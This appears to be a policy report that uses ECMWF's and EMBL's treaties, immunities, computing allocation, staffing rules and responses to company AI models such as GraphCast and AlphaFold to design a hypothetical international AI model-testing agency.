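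EMBL's six sites are in only five of its 29 member states, and the four largest contributors each host at least one. Small countries, including Iceland, Luxembourg and Estonia, bid for ECMWF's sites, but Italy and Germany won. If an AI agency awards its sites to whoever offers the most, the richest members will probably win them. The agency could give small members something else, such as a guaranteed share of the computer.

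### What immunity covers

ECMWF's members agreed on its legal protection in a protocol to the convention, and each hosting agreement adds detail. According to ECMWF's *Convention and Protocol*, the protection is there so that no state makes money from taxing what the other members pay and no state's laws take precedence over the others'.

ECMWF's *Amended Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities* (2004) makes its premises and archives inviolable. Authorities in the country where ECMWF has its headquarters can enter only if the Director-General or a deputy agrees, although they can assume consent in a fire or similar emergency. The German agreement applies the same rule to the Bonn office, whose head gives consent.

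ECMWF also pays no customs duties on equipment it needs for its work, and members waive or refund the sales tax on large purchases. At Italy's standard value added tax rate of 22%, the tax on a supercomputer contract the size of ECMWF's last one would be about €18 million.

National courts generally cannot hear cases about ECMWF's official work or seize its property, except in matters of traffic accidents, deductions from staff salaries and the enforcement of arbitration awards. The Council can also waive immunity in a particular case. If someone asks for a waiver and ECMWF does not refuse within fifteen days, it loses its immunity in that case. An AI agency might drop this deadline, because a company whose model had failed a test would have a strong reason to sue.

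People with a claim against ECMWF can go to arbitration instead of court. ECMWF must put an arbitration clause in most written contracts, and anyone it harms in other ways can also demand arbitration. The same rules could be expensive for an AI agency. If it leaked the weights of a company's unreleased model, the company might claim billions, far more than ECMWF's states contribute in a year. The agency would need insurance, a limit on damages or a guarantee from its members.

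The two agreements also define archives differently. The British agreement from 1977 lists items such as letters, films and recordings that belong to ECMWF or are in its possession. The newer German agreement covers any medium, whoever owns it, and all the information it contains. The German wording would suit an AI agency better, because a company would still own the weights it lent for testing.

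### If the host wanted the machines

Under rules like ECMWF's, an AI agency could turn away host-country police who arrived with a warrant for a model it was testing. ECMWF's agreement with Britain lets officials ask for access if they give reasons, but the Director decides whether to let them in and on what conditions.

However, Article 21 of the protocol leaves a large gap by preserving each member's right to take "all precautionary measures necessary in the interests of its security". A government has little reason to use this clause over weather forecasts, but it might well do so over an AI model that could design weapons or break into power stations. The agency could take the dispute to arbitration, as ECMWF can, but the host might have copied the model's weights long before the arbitrators met. A treaty for an AI agency should therefore say what the host can do in an emergency. For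 example, it might let the host demand that a machine be switched off but forbid it to enter the building or copy anything.

ECMWF's members must exempt the equipment it needs from their import and export restrictions. The United States is not a member, so this does not help ECMWF get American chips. If the United States joined an AI agency with the same clause, it would be promising to let the agency's processors leave the country. That promise would be very useful, but the United States could still cite its security to block the exports.

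A host could also put pressure on the agency without entering the building, because it controls the electricity, water and network connections. Britain promised only its best efforts to supply ECMWF, with the same priority as its own weather service. Germany promised the priority it gives to its federal ministries. A host could also conscript staff who are its citizens, as the protocol allows, and in a crisis these might include the people who run the computers. Germany gave up this right for ECMWF's staff.

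Technical precautions can make a seizure less rewarding. The agency could encrypt stored weights and divide the keys among officials in several countries, so that whoever seized the disks could not read them. Encryption would not protect a model that was running during the seizure, or stop the host from using the processors for its own work. The agency could also divide its computers between two countries. That would suit testing and safety research, but a frontier training run needs thousands of processors in one place.

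The agency would need time to move if the host left the treaty. If Britain left ECMWF, their agreement would continue for "a reasonable period" while ECMWF transferred its operations, but the agreement does not define that period. ECMWF's move to Bologna took more than five years, whereas a member can leave in little more than two. An AI agency should have the right to stay for at least five years after its host withdraws.

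The countries best able to supply land, power and money may also have the strongest motive to interfere, because they have their own AI companies. A medium-sized member without a frontier AI company looks like a safer host for an agency that tests models. It might offer less money and have weaker defences against foreign spies, so the other members would have to help with funding and security.

### How ECMWF shares its computer

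Member states use their 25% share of ECMWF's computing capacity for research, with priority for weather forecasting. Some of this share goes to special projects, for which scientists apply through their national weather service. ECMWF divides the rest among the member states, partly in equal shares and partly according to their contributions. Co-operating States' access depends on their separate agreements.

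Mixing the two principles helps small members. Suppose 23 states divided a third of the 25% equally and the rest by contribution. A state that provided a fraction c of the contributions would get this share of the whole machine:

0.25 × (1/3 × 1/23 + 2/3 × c)

A state that paid 20% of the contributions would get 3.7% of the machine, and one that paid 1% would get 0.53%, so the first would pay 20 times as much but get only seven times as much computing. On ECMWF's current machine, the smaller share would be about 5,300 processor cores, still useful to a small weather service.

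National weather services can also run time-critical jobs on ECMWF's machine. Many services have a regional model, which forecasts the weather over a small area in fine detail but needs a global forecast for the conditions at its edges. ECMWF can start a regional job automatically as soon as the global forecast reaches the right stage. For the more important jobs, its operators watch for failures day and night. The country gets its forecast sooner than if it had to download the global data first, and it does not need its own supercomputer.

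An AI agency could share its machine with members in a similar way. National AI institutes could use a quarter of the processors to study open-weight models, with a faster queue for urgent work, such as testing a model that criminals had just started to use. This would give small members a practical reason to keep paying. But the agency would have to keep enough capacity for its own tests, because members are likely to want the machine most when a new model comes out.

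### Open data and secret models

EMBL-EBI does not need to ration most of its data in this way. Anyone can search its public databases without applying, including people in countries that pay EMBL nothing. One more download of a protein structure costs very little, whereas nobody else can use a processor during an hour given to one user. ECMWF likewise has opened its real-time forecasts to everyone but still limits who can use its supercomputer.

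EMBL-EBI does restrict some data. It runs the European Genome-phenome Archive with a research centre in Barcelona, which holds genetic and health data that could identify study participants. Researchers must apply for each dataset, and a committee chosen by the institution that deposited the data decides whether to grant access. An AI agency could likewise require separate applications and keep records of who has seen what, but it should not let the depositor decide, because a company that did badly in the first round of tests could then refuse a second. The treaty should instead require access for named testers and forbid them to use the weights for anything except testing.

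Even this archive exists to share data with approved researchers, who can often download it. An agency holding unreleased models would have to stop almost everyone from copying the weights, including its own staff and the governments that fund it. A thief could run the models anywhere and remove their safeguards, and the agency could not get the weights back.

ECMWF needs security mainly to keep its forecasts running and its data intact. The Bologna data centre has controlled entry, intruder alarms and cameras, and ECMWF's annual report describes a major review of cybersecurity in 2025, with simulated phishing attacks on staff. The hosting agreements, however, are written for an organisation with few secrets. The region handles shared site security in Bologna. In Bonn, other organisations can use spare parts of the campus, and city repair workers have standing permission to enter if they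 announce each visit. The British agreement promises member states "the freest possible access" to ECMWF's meteorological information.

An AI agency would have to remove that promise and control its own gates. It could divide its computers into an open part for members' research and a sealed part for unreleased models, with separate buildings, networks and administrators. No outside user would have an account on the sealed part, and even the Director-General would not need to see the weights. The agency could share test results with every member, but it should decide in advance how much detail to include. All members would benefit from knowing that a model can help make a biological weapon, but the prompts that produced the instructions would be dangerous in any member's hands.

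## Recruiting and keeping scientists and engineers

An AI agency would have to recruit from the same small group of people as the companies it examined, and it could not offer them shares. ECMWF and EMBL have a milder version of this problem. Both pay salaries free of national income tax and help with moving, schools and childcare, but they expect most of their scientists to leave within nine years.

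### ECMWF's contracts

ECMWF employs core staff for its permanent work and project staff for particular programmes. A core employee starts on a contract of two to five years, which ECMWF can renew for up to five more. Under the *Staff Regulations of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (2023), fixed-term service normally ends after nine years in total. In one job advertisement, ECMWF offered a four-year contract and a possible second contract of up to five years.

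After five years, ECMWF can also offer a contract with no end date. It normally keeps these for technical and administrative support staff, such as engineers, analysts and accountants. Scientists and managers get them only in exceptional cases.

This split suits an organisation that buys a supercomputer every few years. An engineer who joined in June 2017, when ECMWF first asked manufacturers about replacing its Crays, would have completed nine years of service in June 2026, six months before the next supercomputer contract was due to start. With a permanent contract, the same engineer could use what they learned from one purchase in the next.

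ECMWF seems to apply the nine-year limit loosely. In *Decision In Case No 4* (2018), its Appeals Board, which hears disputes between the organisation and its staff, considered the case of a personnel officer who had worked there for almost 17 years on four successive fixed-term contracts. Management argued that it renews contracts in principle until retirement age, depending on what the service needs. The officer claimed that 19 of the 23 colleagues who had turned 60 since July 2013 had stayed on, though ECMWF disputed the figures. The case concerned an administrator's retirement date, so it is weak evidence of how long scientists stay.

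Project staff have less job security because their contracts depend on the project and its funding. ECMWF hired one scientist for Destination Earth in September 2022 on a contract that ended in May 2024, about two weeks before the programme's first phase ended (ECMWF, 2024). The programme continued, but ECMWF did not renew the contract, and the scientist appealed. ECMWF received another appeal in June 2025 over a Destination Earth contract with the same dates.

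People on ECMWF contracts of two years or less do not get some benefits, including pension rights. They become eligible if they stay for more than two years without a break, but ECMWF does not pay the missed allowances retroactively. An AI agency that hired evaluators on such short contracts would save some money, but many of them would leave before they had tested more than one or two generations of models.

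### Who can apply

ECMWF normally hires only citizens of its Member and Co-operating States. It can make exceptions for all but the most senior grades if it has a strong need, and the Director-General must tell the Council about each exception. EMBL has no nationality restriction for the scientists who lead its research groups. In 2025, 631 of its 1,990 full-time-equivalent personnel (32%) came from countries outside its membership, according to EMBL's *People, Processes, Places*.

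ECMWF's nationality rule would hurt an AI agency more than it hurts a weather centre. If China and India were not members, for example, the agency could not hire a large share of the world's AI researchers. It could instead hire from any country, as EMBL does, and vet everyone who needed access to secret models. Vetting takes time, but nationality is a poor way to judge who might leak secrets.

Another of ECMWF's rules would threaten an AI agency's independence. If a state leaves, ECMWF can dismiss staff who are citizens of that state unless the Council decides otherwise. If a government threatened to withdraw from an AI agency with this rule because its leading company was about to fail a test, evaluators from that country would know that their jobs were at risk. An AI agency should let staff keep their jobs whatever their governments do.

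ECMWF also tries to recruit scientists from national weather services, universities and other public bodies, which give them leave for a limited period. These recruits have a job to return to, and the weather service gets back someone who knows ECMWF's systems. An AI agency could do the same with national AI institutes, but it should not let people on leave from a government institute lead tests of that country's companies.

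### Pay, tax and benefits

ECMWF is one of six Co-ordinated Organisations, along with NATO, the Council of Europe, the OECD, the European Space Agency and EUMETSAT. A joint committee makes recommendations on pay and allowances, and ECMWF's Council adopts them for ECMWF staff. The committee had produced 320 reports by the end of 2022.

ECMWF's grades run from C1 to A7, each with a series of pay steps. New staff normally start on the lowest step of the lower grade for their post, but ECMWF can start them higher if their experience justifies it. A shared scale saves each council from negotiating pay from scratch, but it makes it awkward to give a large rise only to one group of staff in short supply, such as machine-learning engineers.

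The benefits are most generous to people who move abroad with children. ECMWF's *Employment conditions and benefits for staff appointed to the Centre's core activities* lists an expatriation allowance of 10% of basic salary for the first five years. The allowance then falls each year, reaching zero in the tenth. ECMWF also pays 70% of eligible school costs for expatriates' children, up to a limit, and about £280 a month for each child. Staff get 30 days of holiday a year, and new mothers get 20 weeks of leave on full pay.

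Staff who leave at the nine-year limit do not qualify for a pension. They contribute 12.9% of their basic salary, but a pension at 63 requires ten years of service, so they get a leaving allowance instead. An AI agency that wanted people to move on should let them take their pension rights to their next employer after any length of service.

EMBL-EBI's job advertisements show what a comparable scientist or engineer earns. Its *Staff Scientist* advertisement is for a post that requires a PhD and at least five years' experience in genomics, genetics or AI. Pay starts at £4,825.25 a month after tax. EMBL-EBI offered £4,206 a month after tax for a technical post one grade lower. Both figures are before pension and insurance contributions.

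| EMBL-EBI post | Starting pay after tax, per year | UK salary that leaves the same after income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Staff scientist, including AI | £57,900 | About £76,000 |
| Technical post | £50,500 | About £63,000 |

The last column uses British tax bands for 2026–27 and leaves out social security. Family and non-resident allowances are additional to these figures, so a scientist who moves to Britain with two children would receive noticeably more than a single British colleague.

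AI companies pay far more. In 2025, Anthropic was already advertising research-engineer jobs in the United States at over $300,000 a year, excluding shares. At $1.30 to the pound, $300,000 is about £230,000. British income tax would reduce that to about £140,000, nearly two and a half times what the EMBL-EBI scientist takes home. The tax exemption therefore only narrows the gap, which would otherwise be about three to one. Shares widen it, and for early employees they can be worth far more than the salary.

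The pay at a government institute is a better target for an AI agency. Britain's AISI advertised technical posts in 2025 at up to £145,000 before tax, or about £94,000 after income tax. An agency with tax-free salaries could match the after-tax figure by paying about 60% more than EMBL-EBI's starting salary for a staff scientist.

The agency could afford to match company salaries for a few people. Raising 100 specialists from £57,900 to £140,000 would cost £8.2 million a year before pensions, about 13% of what ECMWF's states contributed in 2024. It would be harder to explain to the other staff why they earned less than half as much. The agency would do best to set up a separate pay scale for scarce technical jobs before it hired anyone, since a council would find it much harder to add one later.

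### What else attracts people

EMBL gives young scientists independence earlier than many universities do. According to EMBL's *Group leader recruitment*, a new group leader gets enough money for a team of four or five without needing outside grants. EMBL pays for the leader, a technician, two PhD students on average and a year of a postdoctoral researcher's time. It also provides shared equipment and specialists, and does not charge the group for overheads.

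An AI agency could offer each research leader a small team and a guaranteed share of the computer. Unlike universities, it would also have access to unreleased models from several companies. Some researchers would accept lower pay for this access, although nobody knows how many.

The agency would probably have to be stricter than EMBL-EBI about where people work. Most of the team advertising EMBL-EBI's technical post spend two days a week on site and three at home. ECMWF normally requires staff to work on its premises, partly because its legal immunities apply there. People who handled secret model weights would also have to work on site, so the agency should put its offices in a city where they would want to live.

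Limits on publishing are also likely to cause friction with staff. ECMWF's staff need the Director-General's consent to publish anything about its work, but the Director-General must give valid reasons for refusing. An AI agency would have to refuse more often, and researchers who build their reputations on papers would want the same right to an explanation.

### EMBL's nine-year rule

EMBL normally employs staff members for no more than nine years. Group leaders start with a five-year contract. The Scientific Advisory Committee must endorse their appointment, and if it later reviews their work favourably, they can stay for up to four more years.

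EMBL's time limit on employment also applies to jobs outside research. EMBL-EBI's technical post, like its staff scientist job, is for three years, renewable to a maximum of nine. EMBL makes exceptions for some senior people. Peer Bork, the late interim Director General, worked at EMBL Heidelberg for more than 30 years and led its structural and computational biology unit for 20 of them.

EMBL gives two reasons for the turnover. It wants a steady supply of young group leaders, who in its view share ideas and equipment more readily than established professors with large laboratories. It also wants people to take what they have learned back to the member states. This gives a country such as Lithuania, which has no EMBL site, another return on its contributions.

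EMBL's *People, Processes, Places* for 2024 offers some support for this second reason. Of the 6,281 alumni EMBL counted, 82% lived in member or associate member states and about 12% in North America. The figures do not separate people who left because of the nine-year limit from those who left earlier, and many would have settled in Europe anyway. But almost a third of EMBL's current personnel come from outside its membership, so it may well be bringing some scientists to Europe who then stay.

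Moritz Gerstung's career shows how the system is meant to work. He led a research group at EMBL-EBI, EMBL's British site, and now heads the division of AI in oncology at DKFZ, the German cancer research centre. He also helped develop an EMBL-EBI model that estimates people's long-term risk of more than 1,000 diseases.

EMBL's Council adopts the staff rules, so the members could change the nine-year limit without amending the treaty. CERN changed its own limit in March 2015, when it began to let some fixed-term staff stay for up to eight years, although their first contract still could not exceed five. One reason, according to CERN's *Staff Contract Policy*, was that each new recruit brings fixed costs for recruitment, moving and the end-of-contract payment. CERN also awards some contracts with no end date.

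### When staff challenge a contract decision

Treaty bodies are generally immune from employment suits in national courts, so ECMWF's staff take disputes to its Appeals Board. EMBL accepts the jurisdiction of the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, according to the *ILOAT 107th Session Case Review Table* from FICSA, a federation of international civil servants' associations.

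The tribunal does not give staff on fixed-term contracts a right to renewal, but it requires employers to give reasons for refusing one. FICSA's *Non renewal of appointment for unsatisfactory service* suggests that the tribunal uses this requirement to take account of people's reasonable hopes of stable employment.

In February 2009, the tribunal upheld CERN's contract policy in two cases. A year later it ruled against CERN in a similar case, according to CERN's *TU PATERE LEGEM QUAM IPSE FECISTI* (2010), roughly "obey the law that you made yourself". CERN had told an employee that it would consider their application for a long-term contract for six openings, but considered it for only one. These rulings suggest that a treaty body can limit how long people stay, provided it follows its own procedure.

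ECMWF has faced similar complaints about procedure. In a case that ECMWF (2020) describes, a software developer said that a supervisor had explained only verbally that the job was ending because ECMWF would outsource the work. The developer accepted that fixed-term contracts carry no promise of renewal but argued that ECMWF should have given its reasons officially.

It would be even more important for an AI agency to give clear written reasons for not renewing a contract. If it declined to renew an evaluator's contract soon after a critical report on a company from a powerful member state, outsiders would suspect pressure even if there had been none. An independent tribunal could examine the reasons, and managers would be more careful if they knew staff could appeal.

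### How many people leave each year

In a workforce of constant size, the number of people who leave each year, D, is the headcount N divided by the average stay T in years:

D = N / T

The nine-year limit means that at least 11% of the staff it covers must leave each year, because one ninth leave even if everyone stays the full nine years. If the average stay is five years, 20% leave each year.

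The average stay at EMBL-EBI can fall well below nine years because contracts last three years. If nobody leaves mid-contract and 70% of staff continue at each of two renewals, the average stay is 3 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7²), or about 6.6 years, and about 15% of staff leave each year.

Exempt staff reduce the total. If a fraction e of the staff are exempt and stay for an average of Tₑ years, while the others stay for T years, the number leaving is

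D = N × ((1 − e) / T + e / Tₑ)

The table shows how many of EMBL's 1,256 staff would leave each year if exempt staff stayed for 25 years on average. The exempt shares are only examples, because EMBL's personnel figures do not include the number of exempt staff.

| Share exempt | Others stay nine years | Others stay five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 251 |
| 10% | 131 | 231 |
| 20% | 122 | 211 |
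| 30% | 113 | 191 |

Even with 30% of its staff exempt, EMBL would have to replace at least 113 people a year, or 9%. The average stay of the other staff affects turnover much more than the number of exemptions does.

New staff also take time to learn the job. If each recruit loses the equivalent of half a year's work while learning and stays for T years, the organisation loses 0.5/T of its capacity. This is about 6% with a nine-year stay and 10% with a five-year stay. At EMBL's size, the difference equals the work of about 56 full-time people.

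Each departure affects a small team more than a large one. A team of six engineers loses someone every 18 months on average if each stays nine years, and every 10 months if each stays five. Such a team might have to run a supercomputer day and night, so it could easily be short of an expert when something broke.

### What the organisations publish about retention

Neither ECMWF nor EMBL includes a staff turnover rate or an average length of service in its main annual figures. ECMWF's annual report for 2025 also has no figures for applicants per post or unfilled vacancies. It does show that ECMWF made 42.5% of its job offers to women in 2025, up from 29% in 2015.

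Headcounts do not show how many staff leave. ECMWF had about 529 staff at the end of 2024 and reported 578 for 2025, an increase of 49. It could have hired 49 people and lost nobody, or hired 149 and lost 100.

In 2025 EMBL received 2,949 applications to its PhD programme and took on 49 new students, about 60 applications per place. This shows that young biologists want to train there, but EMBL may still find it hard to hire experienced software engineers, who have many more employers to choose from.

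EMBL also had 249 postdoctoral researchers. During the year, 63 arrived and 45 left, so departures were about 18% of the total. Postdoctoral jobs are temporary almost everywhere, so this rate is a poor guide to how long permanent engineers or group leaders would stay.

EMBL appears to be improving its data on staff and their later careers. In a job advertisement, *HR Systems Analyst*, it sought someone to replace one-off reports with standard measures of things like turnover, skills gaps and succession. It has also been asking alumni how their time at EMBL affected their careers (EMBL, 2026).

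The alumni figures for 2024 are by country, so they do not show how many people went to AI companies. A scientist who left for a public hospital in London and one who left for an AI company there would both count as living in a member state. This distinction would matter a great deal to an AI agency, which should record where its staff come from, why they leave and who employs them next, and publish the totals every year.

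### Planned turnover at an AI agency

Regular turnover makes more sense in AI than in biology because AI changes so quickly. Someone with nine years at an agency would have joined in 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. New recruits would bring recent experience of how companies train their systems. Former staff would spread the agency's methods to national institutes and universities, much as EMBL's alumni do.

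But a fixed limit would also force evaluators who were happy in their jobs to look for new ones, often at the companies they had examined. An evaluator in year eight might hesitate to anger a company that could offer them a job a year later. ECMWF tells core staff nine months ahead whether it will renew their contracts. This is considerate, but at an AI agency it would let departing staff keep access to secret models for most of a year after learning they had to go.

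The agency should probably set different contract terms for different jobs. Staff who run and secure the computers could get permanent contracts after a few years, as at ECMWF. Safety researchers could have a time limit like EMBL's, since their work benefits most from new ideas and many could go on to universities. Evaluators should be able to stay as long as they do good work, but the agency could assign them to test different companies every two or three years to keep them from growing too close to any one.

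Suppose such an agency had 200 technical staff: 40 operators who stayed for 15 years on average, 100 evaluators who stayed for seven and 60 researchers who stayed for five. About 29 people, or 14% of the staff, would leave each year. Roughly 14 of them would be evaluators, so the agency would have to recruit and vet slightly more than one new evaluator a month.

The agency could require departing evaluators to wait six months before joining a company they had tested, and pay their salaries in the meantime. Paying all 14 would add about 7% to the evaluators' wage bill. According to *Employee benefits*, EMBL-EBI already supports staff whose contracts have expired, though that support is meant to help people who are out of work. Good candidates might accept a six-month wait, and in that time some of what departing evaluators know about unreleased models would go out of date.

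Recruits from AI companies know where a model's weaknesses are likely to be, but they may still have friends at their old employer, or shares in it. The agency should require them to sell any shares in AI companies and keep them off tests of their former employer's models for perhaps two years. If they can't sell because the company is private, they could work on other companies' models or on the agency's own systems.

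An AI agency would also need stricter rules on outside work than ECMWF's. ECMWF staff must ask permission to take a second job, but they can go ahead if the Director-General does not refuse within three months. The AI agency should treat silence as a refusal, because an evaluator might be asking to advise an AI company.

ECMWF also forbids former staff to use its intellectual property without written permission. This rule works reasonably well for software, but an evaluator could remember secret test questions and describe them to a new employer without copying any files. The agency would have to treat the tests a departing evaluator knew well as partly exposed, and replace the most important ones before the waiting period ended.

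## Keeping up when private companies overtake the field

In 2022 and 2023, technology companies built AI models that could forecast the weather on a single processor and matched or beat ECMWF's physics-based model on many measures. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had already made a similar advance in biology with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. ECMWF responded by building an AI model, while EMBL-EBI worked with DeepMind to publish AlphaFold's predictions.

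### How ECMWF lost its lead

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves equations for how air, heat and water move between them. An AI model learns from past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over a few hours. To forecast ten days ahead in six-hour steps, it makes 40 predictions, using each one as the starting point for the next.

The data on past weather came from ECMWF, whose ERA5 dataset reconstructs the whole atmosphere hour by hour from 1940 onward. ECMWF made it by combining old observations with short forecasts from its physics-based model, which fill the gaps between weather stations, balloons and satellites. Most AI models also need ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, to start each new forecast. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan report in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that the vast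 majority of AI weather systems depend on these two products.

ECMWF researchers had explored AI weather models by 2018, but companies were the first to make them competitive. NVIDIA introduced FourCastNet in February 2022, and Huawei's Pangu-Weather and DeepMind's GraphCast followed later that year. Lee (2026) reports in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* that GraphCast beat ECMWF's main physics forecast on more than 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, whereas a physics forecast needs roughly a thousand conventional processors.

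DeepMind did that comparison itself, but ECMWF could check it. The companies had released their models' weights, so ECMWF ran several of the models on its own computers every day.

### ECMWF builds its own model

ECMWF had a first version of AIFS running by October 2023, 20 months after NVIDIA introduced FourCastNet. *AIFS – ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) says that AIFS drew on the published designs of GraphCast and of an earlier model by the researcher Ryan Keisler. The first version's grid points were about 110 km apart, and ECMWF reduced the spacing to about 31 km in February 2024.

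ECMWF published the experimental forecasts while it improved the model. It put the single-forecast version, AIFS Single, into regular service on 25 February 2025, three years after FourCastNet. The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, followed on 1 July and produces 51 forecasts at a time.

Training took little computing. Lang and colleagues used 64 Nvidia A100 GPUs for about a week, or roughly 10,750 GPU-hours, which would cost about $32,000 to rent at $3 per GPU-hour. ECMWF could cover the whole project, including the earlier experiments, with borrowed computer time and a modest allocation from its Council.

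ECMWF (2025) estimates that a forecast from its AI model, AIFS, uses about a thousandth of the energy of a physics-based one. The estimate excludes the energy used to train AIFS and to run the physics-based system that supplies its starting point.

### What the tests found

ECMWF has tested AIFS against its physics-based model over long periods, with two forecasts a day. Lang et al. and Moldovan et al. compared single forecasts, and Lang and Magnusson (2025) compared the two models' ensembles in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*.

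| Test | Period | Lead times | Result for AIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | 2022 | Days 1–10 | Errors about 10% lower through most of the lower atmosphere |
| Moldovan and colleagues | 2023 | Days 1–10 | A gain of 12 to 24 hours in the medium range |
| Lang and Magnusson | March 2024 to March 2025 | Days 1–15 | Up to 25% better for conditions above the surface |

A gain of 24 hours means a six-day forecast from AIFS is as accurate as a five-day forecast from the physics-based model. ECMWF's annual report for 2025 gives typical error reductions of 5–15% in the medium range for most variables, both at the surface and higher up, and gains of up to 20% for the ensemble, including for surface temperature.

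Scoring an ensemble is harder than scoring one forecast, because it should show how uncertain the weather is as well as come close to what happens. The usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For m forecasts x₁ to xₘ and an observed value y, it is

CRPS = (1/m) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/2m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first part is the average error, and the second lowers the score when the forecasts disagree. Lower scores are better. If the temperature turns out to be 13°C, two forecasts of 10°C and 14°C score 2 − 1 = 1. Two forecasts of 10°C score 3, because both are 3°C too low and their agreement suggests too much certainty. ECMWF trained AIFS ENS to minimise a version of this score.

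AIFS is weaker on fine detail and extremes. Each of its grid cells covers about 12 times the area of a cell in the physics-based ensemble, which has a 9 km grid. Moldovan and colleagues found that AIFS predicted more than 10 mm of rain too rarely, partly because its training rewarded smooth forecasts. Lang and Magnusson found that AIFS ENS was worse than the physics-based ensemble at predicting wind near the ground. In April 2025, a storm dropped as much as 446 mm of rain on the southern Alps in a day. Both ensembles gave early warning but underestimated the peak, and AIFS ENS underestimated it by more.

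Other cases favour AIFS. It predicted the record snowfall on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025 ten days ahead, earlier than the physics-based model, even though its training data included no similar event. But one storm is weak evidence, and Lee describes a broader study, published in *Science Advances* in May 2026, in which ECMWF's physics-based model consistently beat the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Those results may not apply to AIFS, but they support ECMWF's decision to keep running both systems.

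An AI agency should expect the same problem with average scores. A model could pass 99% of its safety tests and still fail on the rare request that matters most, so the agency should report results for the most dangerous tasks separately.

### Company models in 2025 and 2026

The companies kept improving too. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepMind's GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on more than 96% of measures in forecasts for 2023. NVIDIA's *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports that its model also beat that ensemble, with a sixtieth of the computing, and was competitive with GenCast.

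ECMWF started by borrowing from company research, and within about two years it was contributing methods of its own. Lang and Magnusson say that NVIDIA and DeepMind adopted the CRPS-based training approach that ECMWF had used for its ensemble.

Google launched WeatherNext 3 in September 2026 and put it into products including Search, Maps and its Gemini assistant (*Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*, 2026). In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) compared the model's live forecasts with those of the second version of AIFS ENS from 1 July to 11 August. WeatherNext 3 was about 10% better on average for conditions above the surface in the first week, and it predicted temperatures at weather stations more accurately. AIFS ENS roughly matched Google's previous model on temperature and did better on rain.

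Rasp and colleagues equate a 5% improvement with about six hours of extra warning, so 10% would be about 12 hours. Forecasts traditionally took a decade to improve by a day, so this gap equals about five years of progress at the old pace. Google ran the test itself, and it covered only six weeks of one summer, but the lead is large enough that ECMWF is probably behind again.

ECMWF could once have checked this by running the rival model itself. ECMWF says it stopped running the companies' models in May 2026, when it introduced AIFS v2. Those models were getting old, and WeatherNext 3 runs on Google's systems. An AI agency should make running other developers' models part of its permanent work, because otherwise those developers will supply most of the comparisons.

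### Why Google still needs ECMWF

Google trained WeatherNext 3 on ERA5 and ECMWF's operational data, and the model still uses ECMWF's analysis as a starting point. In May 2026, ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system, which changed the analysis. Clare, Hahner and colleagues found in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the first version of AIFS performed worse on the new data, with surface temperature errors rising by up to 20%. ECMWF had to retrain AIFS and switch to the new versions of AIFS and the physics-based system on the same day. Google also included almost four months of ECMWF's trial data in WeatherNext 3's training to prepare it for the change.

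Google could switch to another weather centre's analysis, but it would have to retrain its model and might lose accuracy. ECMWF therefore remains useful to Google, even though Google makes better forecasts.

That position may not last. WeatherNext 3 also takes in satellite images directly, which lets it produce a new forecast every hour instead of every six. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes the centre's own experimental system, which now runs in real time and predicts the weather directly from observations, without an analysis. If such systems become good enough, companies may still need the satellites and weather stations but not ECMWF's analysis.

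### How ECMWF caught up

ECMWF's most obvious advantage was its archive. Moldovan and colleagues improved AIFS by about 4–6% in its first operational design, and most of the gains outside rainfall came from more data. They extended the ERA5 training period by two years and fine-tuned the model on ECMWF's analyses from 2016 to 2022, whereas the earlier version had used only those from 2019 and 2020.

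ECMWF caught up with the companies when most weather services did not. Its archive was only part of the reason, because the companies had much of the same data. ECMWF also had decades of practice in delivering forecasts, with software for checking accuracy, a system for sending out results, and staff on duty day and night. Its scientists knew where the training data was unreliable. A new research group could have trained a similar model but would have needed years to build a dependable service around it.

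ECMWF and national weather services jointly built Anemoi, open-source software for preparing training data, training weather models and running the trained models. ECMWF (2026) lists 12 national services in the collaboration, including those of France, Germany, Norway and the UK. Norway used Anemoi to build a regional model, Bris, and Germany used it to build a global model, AICON. Members therefore got tools they could adapt as well as better forecasts from ECMWF. The partners have also tried Bris in Malawi, where the weather service has little computing power of its own.

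An AI agency could build its testing software in the same way, with national AI institutes writing parts of it and using it for their own work. Inspect, the open-source testing framework published by Britain's AISI, would be a sensible starting point. The institutes would leave secret test questions out of the shared code.

ECMWF had two further advantages that an AI agency might lack. Companies and independent researchers had published their weather model designs, whereas frontier AI companies now keep most of their methods secret. Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right. An AI agency that rates a model as safe might wait years for evidence that the rating was wrong, and by then the developer would have replaced the model.

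### AlphaFold and EMBL-EBI

A protein's shape largely determines what it does, but finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In November 2020, AlphaFold 2 came far ahead of every other entry in CASP, a contest to predict shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as experiments.

AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, which scientists around the world had filled over five decades, and from much larger collections of protein sequences. EMBL-EBI helps run both the Protein Data Bank and UniProt, the main public database of protein sequences. Like ECMWF, it had helped build the data that let a company overtake public research.

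EMBL-EBI worked with DeepMind rather than trying to build a competing model. In July 2021 they opened the AlphaFold Database with about 365,000 predicted protein structures, including those of nearly every human protein. A year later they expanded it to more than 200 million structures, covering most of the proteins in UniProt.

The database still offers more than 200 million structures for free in 2026. Its CC BY 4.0 licence allows any use, including commercial use, with credit. The full collection is about 23 terabytes compressed, less than 0.01% of EMBL-EBI's raw storage. DeepMind could easily have hosted it alone, so disk space was probably not the reason for the partnership. Biologists already used EMBL-EBI's databases every day, and EMBL-EBI could link each prediction to what they knew about the protein.

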